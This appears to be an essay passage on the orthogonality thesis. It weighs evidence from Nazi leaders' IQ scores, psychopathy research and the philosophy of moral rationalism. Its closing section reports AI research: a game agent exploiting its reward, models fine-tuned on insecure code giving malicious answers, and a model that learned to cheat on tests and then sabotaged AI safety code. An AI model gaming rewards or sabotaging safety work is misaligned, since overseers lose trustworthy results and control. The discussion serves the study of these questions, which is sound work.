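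### The Nuremberg scores

Intelligence test results exist for the leaders of Nazi Germany tried at Nuremberg. Gustave Gilbert, the American prison psychologist at the trial, gave the defendants a German version of the Wechsler-Bellevue, the standard adult intelligence test of the time, and published the scores in *Nuremberg Diary* (1947). The 21 men averaged 128, a score that about 3 percent of the population reach. Hjalmar Schacht, the former head of the central bank, scored highest, with 143. Hermann Göring scored 138, Albert Speer 128, and Julius Streicher, who published the antisemitic newspaper *Der Stürmer*, had the lowest score, 106.

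The exact numbers may be off, because Gilbert used a translated test with American norms and tested men in prison who were awaiting trial for their lives. The scoring also compares each man with others his age, so the older defendants' IQs overstate how well they performed in absolute terms. The group's average was 128, and correcting for these problems probably wouldn't bring it down to an ordinary score.

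The average is harder to interpret. Running a ministry or an army takes ability, and people who rise to such posts are probably well above average under any government. To learn whether intelligence made men less likely to serve Hitler, Gilbert would have needed the scores of comparable Germans who refused, and he had no such group. The same problem applies to the Wannsee conference of January 1942, where senior officials coordinated the murder of Europe's Jews. Eight of the fifteen men there held doctorates, mostly in law, but law was the usual training for a senior German official.

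The sentences give slight support to a link between intelligence and morality. The three defendants whom the court acquitted had an average IQ of 136, compared with 128 for the seven it sent to prison and 126 for the eleven it condemned to death. With so few men, the differences may well be due to chance, or the more intelligent defendants may have avoided direct involvement in the crimes or argued their cases better.

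Some people deny that such men are intelligent enough to count as counterexamples. In one online exchange about the orthogonality thesis, a commenter said that "intelligent" demagogues are rarely more than two standard deviations above average, which the commenter didn't consider highly intelligent. Six of the 21 men Gilbert tested scored above that line, though they were mostly ministers and commanders, and nobody tested Hitler or Stalin. Another commenter replied that the label doesn't matter if someone is clever enough to take over a country and kill several million people. That is a good reason to fear a machine of merely human ability, but it doesn't address the first commenter's question of whether goals improve at levels of intelligence that dictators don't reach.

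### Aaronson's wartime argument

Aaronson sees the same history as evidence for his side. He admits that some Nazis had doctorates and professorships, but calls them "mostly mediocrities", resentful of first-rate colleagues such as the physicist Max Planck and the mathematician David Hilbert, who despised Hitler's ideology. He names the physicists Werner Heisenberg and Pascual Jordan as two of the few exceptions. He calls the Second World War a "civilization-scale test of the Orthogonality Thesis" and says the more moral side won partly because its morality attracted smarter and more thoughtful people.

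Gilbert's scores don't refute the remark about mediocrities, because Gilbert tested politicians and officers, not academics. Armstrong's list is stronger evidence against it. Teichmüller was no mediocrity, and Lenard, however resentful, had a Nobel Prize, as did his ally Johannes Stark. Aaronson also says that the philosopher Martin Heidegger is exactly the sort of thinker he would have expected to become a Nazi. That may be true, but Aaronson already knew that Heidegger had become one, and if eminent Nazis are counted as not really first-rate, no evidence could refute the remark. A fair test would rank German academics by their work before 1933, exclude those the regime persecuted, and ask whether the better ones joined the party less often.

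Setting aside the persecuted matters even more for the argument about the war. Aaronson lists fifteen scientists on the Allied side, from Leo Szilard to the codebreaker Bill Tutte. Ten of them had at least one Jewish parent or, in Enrico Fermi's case, a Jewish wife. Germany dismissed Jews from university posts in 1933, and Italy followed in 1938. Whatever these people thought of Hitler's morals, they could not have worked safely for him. (Lise Meitner, who is on the list, refused to work on the atomic bomb at all.)

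Aaronson could answer that persecution was the immorality, and that Germany lost its best minds because of it. This reasonably explains why a cruel state may become weaker. But it concerns how a state's morality affects its supply of talent, whereas the human link concerns how intelligence affects a person's morality. A gifted physicist fleeing to save his family isn't evidence about that effect.

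The outcome of the war is a poor test for other reasons too. It is one event, and people on the winning side judge it in hindsight. The winners included Stalin's Soviet Union, which did most of the fighting on land against Germany. Afterwards the United States hired Wernher von Braun and gave Ishii immunity from prosecution in return for his data, with little regard for either man's morals.

### Mistaken causes and missing concern

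A person can do evil for a cause he believes is right or because he doesn't care about right and wrong, though defenders of the thesis tend to group all these men together. Teichmüller and Lenard thought that Jewish influence was ruining German science, and they seem to have regarded fighting it as a duty. They used their intelligence to serve a bad moral belief, supported by false beliefs about the facts. Göring may be closer to a man without concern for others, and Gilbert later described him as an "amiable psychopath".

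Believers are the harder cases for Aaronson, because he argues that education improves people's goals, and these people were highly educated and could have examined their own ideas. But they are weaker evidence for the orthogonality thesis. A man who kills because he believes in an imaginary conspiracy may ultimately want his own people to be safe, which is a common final goal. The psychopath is better evidence for the thesis, because correcting his factual errors would not change his indifference.

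It is often hard to tell whether a criminal acted from conviction or for personal reasons. Kaczynski published a long manifesto against industrial society and presented his bombings as part of a struggle against it, but prosecutors quoted private journals in which he said his motive was personal revenge.

### When the measure changes

Convictions and famous crimes are only rough guides to morality, and other measures give different results. Michael Zakharin and Timothy Bates tested the verbal, numerical and abstract reasoning of two groups of British adults. They also asked how much participants valued care, equality, proportionality (reward in line with merit), loyalty, authority and purity, which psychologists call moral foundations. Dolan (2025) reports in *People with higher cognitive ability have weaker moral foundations, new study finds* that 463 people completed both parts in the first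 study and 857 in the second, which the researchers had preregistered. In both studies, people with higher scores endorsed all six foundations less strongly, though the associations were modest.

Many people would not count weaker regard for authority or purity as a moral failing, and Aaronson, who praises the Enlightenment, might count it as progress, but he could not say the same of weaker regard for care and equality. Some of the high-IQ offenders whom Oleson interviewed showed a similar detachment, telling him that ordinary rules were important for the general public but not for them. However, a questionnaire records what people say they value, not how they treat others. People also differ in how readily they agree with statements of any kind, and that alone could lower all six scores.

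Bostyn, De Keersmaecker and colleagues (2019), in *Bright mind, moral mind?*, used dilemmas in which sacrificing one person would save several. Intelligence had almost no relation to whether people chose the sacrifice (r = -.02 among 675 people). Hedrih (2024), in *Intelligent individuals tend to value self-directedness and benevolence, study finds*, describes a study of more than 15,000 Australians in which more intelligent people put more weight on benevolence and universalism (concern for everyone's welfare, not just that of one's own group) and less on tradition, conformity and security. Of all these measures, universalism is closest to the wider sympathies that Aaronson credits to education, and its relation with intelligence is positive, as he would expect.

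## Whether psychopaths lack a kind of understanding

A psychopath with an IQ of 130 may still lack part of what people ordinarily mean by intelligence, because an IQ test samples only some mental abilities. Perhaps he can't really grasp why cruelty is wrong, or can't learn from punishment or stick to a plan. If so, he doesn't show that someone can have every part of intelligence without being moral.

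Cleckley gave grounds for this objection. His criteria for psychopathy include poor judgement and a failure to learn from experience. In a passage that Sackris quotes in *The Disunity of Moral Judgment*, Cleckley likens one patient to a colour-blind man. The patient "can repeat the words and say glibly that he understands", but he has no way to discover that he does not understand.

### Railton's argument from learning

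In *Ethical Learning, Natural and Artificial*, Peter Railton (2020) makes the objection part of a theory of how minds develop. He suggests that there may be a "root connection" between learning to respond to evidence and learning to respond to what matters ethically. If so, any machine with high general intelligence could be ethically responsive, and engineers could not easily remove that responsiveness without damaging the machine's ability to solve problems.

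Railton starts with infants. A baby depends on the people around her, so she has to predict what they will do, which is easier once she can represent their goals and beliefs separately from her own. She also has to trust people before she has evidence that they are reliable, because otherwise she would never gather any. By their second year, toddlers help strangers finish a task without a promise of reward. At three or four, children resist an adult's rule if they think it is harmful or unfair. Railton argues that the same skills, such as telling an accident from a deliberate act, serve both prediction and ethics. Adults still rely on cooperation, because language and shared knowledge depend on people mostly being honest with strangers.

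Railton cites psychopaths as "suggestive evidence" and says they have serious deficits in attention, impulse control and the ability to foresee bad outcomes for themselves as well as others. He grants that Machiavellian people can be intelligent and successful. But they succeed by exploiting a community that others sustain, and he thinks AI research needs agents that can build such a community.

A selfish agent without a conscience will also share what it knows as long as it benefits from doing so, and Railton says that agents without human feelings could negotiate terms of cooperation. But a selfish agent might stop cooperating once it no longer needed its partners. His argument therefore depends on whether concern for others develops together with general intelligence, and psychopaths are his main evidence that losing one damages the other.

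### Reason and emotion

Philosophers had already been arguing about psychopaths in the debate over moral rationalism, the view that moral requirements are requirements of reason, so a person who ignores them is in some way irrational. In 2002 Shaun Nichols argued against this view. Psychopaths seem to reason normally but make abnormal moral judgements, so he concluded that moral judgement depends on emotion. A discussion of his work published by IEET, a think tank on emerging technologies, describes a related thought experiment about rational Martians with different emotions from ours. Much like Bostrom's paperclip machine, the Martians would not share our moral norms, and they would not be making an intellectual mistake.

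Heidi Maibom (2005) replies in *Moral unreason* that psychopaths' practical reason is also impaired, so rationalists can explain their immorality just as well as those who trace it to missing emotions. Jeanette Kennett (2006) likewise concludes in *Do psychopaths really threaten moral rationalism?* that the evidence is compatible with rationalism. She has argued elsewhere that psychopaths do not properly understand what it is to have ends, or the reasons that ends give. By contrast, Zavaliy (2012) argues in *On Rational Amoralists* that calling amoral people irrational is either empirically false or conceptually problematic.

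In *Moral Rationalism and Psychopathy*, Coates (2017) prefers another option for rationalists, which is to say that emotions are part of how people respond to reasons, so someone with blunted emotions misses some of those reasons. This may rescue rationalism, but it wouldn't reassure anyone about AI, because a machine could plan very well without anything like those emotions.

Nichols and his critics mostly agreed that psychopaths judge moral questions abnormally, but disagreed about why. Much of their evidence came from one small experiment.

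### Moral judgement

In 1995 the psychologist R. J. R. Blair tested whether psychopaths distinguish moral rules from conventions. Most people do so from early childhood. They say that pupils could talk without raising their hands if the teacher allowed it, but that hitting would be wrong even with the teacher's permission. Of the ten psychopaths Blair tested in a treatment facility, six failed to make the distinction in the usual way. Blair had expected them to treat moral wrongs like breaches of convention, but they treated breaches of convention as seriously as moral wrongs. Sackris points out that men held in a psychiatric institution may have wanted to seem especially strict about rules.

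According to Sackris, every later attempt to replicate the result failed. He also cites a 2020 review of 25 years of research, in which Rasmus Rosenberg Larsen and colleagues concluded that diagnosed psychopaths appear "equally capable" of moral judgement.

Many philosophers have written as if it were established that psychopaths lack moral understanding. Sackris, for instance, quotes Jesse Prinz as holding that psychopaths have no moral concepts or have fundamentally different ones. Wonderly, in *Psychopathy, Agency, and Practical Reason*, writes that theorists tend to agree that psychopaths cannot competently recognise or respond to moral reasons, and that psychopaths typically score at or above average on intelligence tests. The pooled IQ studies do not support the claim about intelligence, and the evidence that psychopaths fail to recognise moral reasons is much weaker than the evidence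 that they fail to respond to them.

In the meta-analysis *Do Psychopathic Individuals Possess a Misaligned Moral Compass?*, Marshall, Watts and Lilienfeld (2016) pooled 27 samples with 4,376 people and found that more psychopathic people gave slightly more atypical answers on tests of moral judgement (r = .14, 95 percent confidence interval .06 to .22). The correlation was .18 in published studies and .03 in unpublished ones. That difference narrowly missed statistical significance, but it suggests that the true relation may be weaker than the pooled estimate.

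Some of the tests scored the reasons people gave, ranking avoiding punishment lowest and universal principles highest. On these tests the correlation was .10 and not significant. The others asked people whether to sacrifice one person to save several, and the correlation was .16. Marshall and colleagues counted willingness to make the sacrifice as the atypical answer, but a utilitarian, who judges acts by their consequences for everyone's welfare, would often call it right.

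Railton offers a reason to side with the majority. In his classes at the University of Michigan, 70 to 80 percent of students typically say they would trust a roommate less after learning he had pushed a man off a footbridge to stop a runaway trolley from killing five others. Railton thinks people's intuitions about such cases partly track what sort of person would do the act. Railton may be right, but then a psychopath's willingness to push is evidence about his character, and he may understand the dilemma perfectly well.

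In a separate analysis, Marshall and colleagues examined questionnaires about which considerations matter morally, completed by 4,294 people. People who were more psychopathic gave less weight to whether someone was harmed (r = -.26). This was the largest of the five correlations, though not reliably larger than the others. This result fits the idea that psychopaths know the rules but care less about what the rules protect. Maaike Cima and colleagues drew that conclusion in 2010 from a small study in which psychopathic offenders judged sacrificial dilemmas much as other people did.

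### Reading and sharing other people's feelings

Moral understanding requires not only knowing the rules but also noticing what other people think and feel, which psychologists call theory of mind. *Psychopathic traits and theory of mind task performance* (Song, Jones and colleagues, 2023) combined 42 studies that used tests with right and wrong answers, such as looking at a photograph of a person's eyes and choosing the word that describes their state of mind. People with stronger psychopathic traits did slightly worse (r = -.13). The deficit was a little larger for interpersonal and affective traits than for impulsive and antisocial ones, as Railton would expect.

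Megías, Gómez-Leal and colleagues found a stronger relation in *The relationship between trait psychopathy and emotional intelligence*. They pooled 13 studies that used a test of perceiving, using, understanding and managing emotions, and higher psychopathy correlated with lower scores (r = -.21). Most of the participants were not patients or prisoners. The correlation strengthened to -.28 without the four studies that used Hare's checklist, the standard measure for offenders, so the relation was weaker in those four.

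General intelligence could explain some of these differences. Song and colleagues tested eight possible influences on their result, but not IQ. In a 2018 study that Railton cites, Sally Olderbak and colleagues attributed psychopathic men's deficits to general mental ability rather than emotion perception. That supports Railton's claim that psychopathy comes with lower intelligence, but it is evidence against a specific deficit in perceiving other people's feelings.

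The table applies the bell-curve calculation used earlier to people whose psychopathy scores are two standard deviations above average. The last column gives the share of them who would do better than the average person on each kind of test. With no correlation, that share would be 50 percent. A negative correlation means that people with higher psychopathy scores tended to do worse or, on tests of moral judgement, to answer less typically.

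| Test | Participants | Correlation with psychopathy | Share above average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moral judgement (Marshall and colleagues) | 4,376 | -.14 | 39% |
| Theory of mind (Song and colleagues) | 7,463 | -.13 | 40% |
| Emotional intelligence (Megías and colleagues) | 2,401 | -.21 | 33% |

The shares are rough because the relation may differ at the extreme. But strongly psychopathic people with above-average understanding would be rare only if the deficits were several times larger.

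Reading a feeling is different from sharing it, and psychopaths do seem to share other people's distress less, though they may be able to share it more than they usually do. Harma Meffert and colleagues showed psychopathic offenders films of one person hurting another's hand, and brain areas associated with empathy responded less than in other men. When the researchers told the offenders to feel with the people in the films, the difference largely disappeared. This is weak evidence, because brain-imaging results on psychopathy often fail to replicate, but it suggests that psychopaths lack interest in others' pain more than the ability to imagine it.

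### Prudence

The case for a broader impairment is stronger for psychopaths' own interests. Hare describes a man who had forgotten his wallet and bludgeoned a shopkeeper to avoid paying for beer. Joseph Newman and colleagues found in experiments that psychopaths tend to miss information outside the focus of their attention. They respond normally to simple punishments, but much less when they are pursuing a reward, and they are slow to unlearn a habit that is no longer rewarded.

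These findings support Maibom's claim that psychopaths' practical reason is impaired, but they are poor evidence for Railton's root connection. The checklist scores people partly on impulsivity and irresponsibility, so any group selected with it will tend to plan badly, whether or not a lack of conscience harms planning. Testing Railton's idea requires looking at callousness separately from impulsivity. The correlation of -.16 between callousness and IQ is evidence of this kind, but it is far too weak to suggest that a mind can't be callous without losing much of its intelligence.

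### Dung's reply

In *Is superintelligence necessarily moral?* (2024), Dung grants that intelligence and moral reasoning may go together but argues that the orthogonality thesis survives, because it separates intelligence from final goals, not from moral reasoning. A superintelligence could answer questions about what it ought to do better than anyone, even if its only final goal was to make paperclips.

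Vincent Müller and Michael Cannon object that humans can reconsider their goals, so a superintelligence should be able to as well. Dung agrees that it could, but asks what would motivate it to do so. If it wants only paperclips, it will judge any change of goal by the effect on paperclips, and giving up the goal would usually mean fewer of them. In a shorter summary of the paper, Dung compares this to someone whose goal is for his football team to win. Losing that goal would be bad for the team, since he might join the opposing side.

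Olle Häggström has spelled out an argument, which Bostrom anticipated, that a superintelligence would be motivated to act morally. If there are objective moral facts, a superintelligence would know them, and according to moral internalism, anyone who sincerely judges that she ought to do something is motivated to do it. Both premises have considerable support among specialists in the foundations of ethics. In a 2020 survey that Dung cites, 65 percent accepted or leaned towards moral realism, the view that such facts exist, and 41 percent accepted or leaned towards internalism.

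Dung answers with the amoralist, a person who understands what morality requires but isn't motivated by it. Internalists don't usually deny that someone could give excellent moral advice and feel no pull to follow it. They say that such a person isn't making genuine moral judgements, or is using moral words without fully meaning them. They can say the same about a machine that says killing is wrong and then turns everyone into paperclips. Dung calls this "not comforting", because internalism doesn't rule out such a machine and implies only that it never sincerely judged killing to be wrong.

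This reply also works for the psychopath. Even if philosophers decide that he doesn't really understand the word "wrong", he has the abilities that make him dangerous if he can predict what other people will condemn and plan around it. The reply doesn't work for a psychopath who plans badly, because planning is part of instrumental intelligence even on Bostrom's narrow definition.

Dung is less convincing against Railton, whom he accuses of neglecting the difference between moral reasoning and goals. Railton defines ethical sensitivity as the capacity to detect ethically relevant features and respond to them appropriately, and he discusses machines that would give other people's goals weight for their own sake. His claim is therefore partly about goals. It is also about what normally develops as a mind learns, whereas Dung's paperclip machine already has its goal. Showing that the machine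 would have no reason to abandon that goal doesn't show that a learner with broad human-like abilities would be likely to acquire it. Dung recognises that Railton's conclusion is strictly compatible with the orthogonality thesis and, if true, would undermine arguments that AI is dangerous.

People also change their final goals, which is awkward for the view that intelligence and goals are independent. Dung suggests that human final goals might be basic drives, such as those for food and oxygen, which people don't revise. But this leaves out most of what people mean by values. He also suggests that intelligence and goals may be independent in AI even if they are not in humans. That is possible, but anyone who relies on it can no longer use psychopaths as evidence about machines and has to look at how machines acquire their goals.

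### Ability and character in trained machines

Dung's own evidence comes from reinforcement learning. Programmers can choose almost any reward, and the system can become very good at earning it. In 2016, OpenAI reported that a program playing a boat-racing game had learned to go round in circles collecting points instead of finishing the race. But a game requires a narrow skill. Dung leaves open whether a system could learn to handle the full range of real-world tasks whatever its reward, and Railton would expect cooperation to matter for those tasks.

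Language models are a better test because their abilities are much broader. The models that praised Hitler after learning to write insecure code came from experiments by Jan Betley, Owain Evans and colleagues in 2025. The team further trained GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, on 6,000 examples in which an assistant gave users code with security holes and didn't warn them. On eight selected questions unrelated to code, the new model gave malicious answers about 20 percent of the time, and the original model gave none. Training on insecure code did not have this effect when the users in the examples asked for it for a computer security class.

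Later in 2025 Edward Turner, Anna Soligo and colleagues trained smaller models on harmful advice, including bad medical advice, and the models gave malicious answers up to 40 percent of the time. About 99 percent of the answers were still coherent. The models clearly hadn't broken down, but they may have lost some ability, since a model can write coherently and still be worse at hard problems.

A defender of the orthogonality thesis can say that a little extra training made a capable model malicious, so its intelligence was not what had kept it well behaved. Aaronson's reading of the result is compatible with this, because he saw links between different kinds of bad behaviour, not between bad behaviour and low ability. Railton's theory, by contrast, predicts that a malicious model should also become worse at solving problems in general. Training on insecure code is a poor test of this, because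 it deliberately teaches the model to program badly.

In a study published in November 2025, Monte MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic gave a model information about ways to cheat on programming tasks and then rewarded it for passing the tests. Once it had learned to cheat, it also began to misbehave in other settings. When they asked it to work on code for AI safety research, it tried to sabotage the work 12 percent of the time. If they told the model during training that cheating was acceptable, it still cheated but mostly did not misbehave in other settings.

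In this experiment, the model became better at earning its reward and its behaviour elsewhere got worse, until the researchers changed the instructions. This is evidence against the default claim that very intelligent machines will be moral without special effort. It doesn't show that more capable models have worse values, because learning to cheat is not the same as becoming more intelligent.
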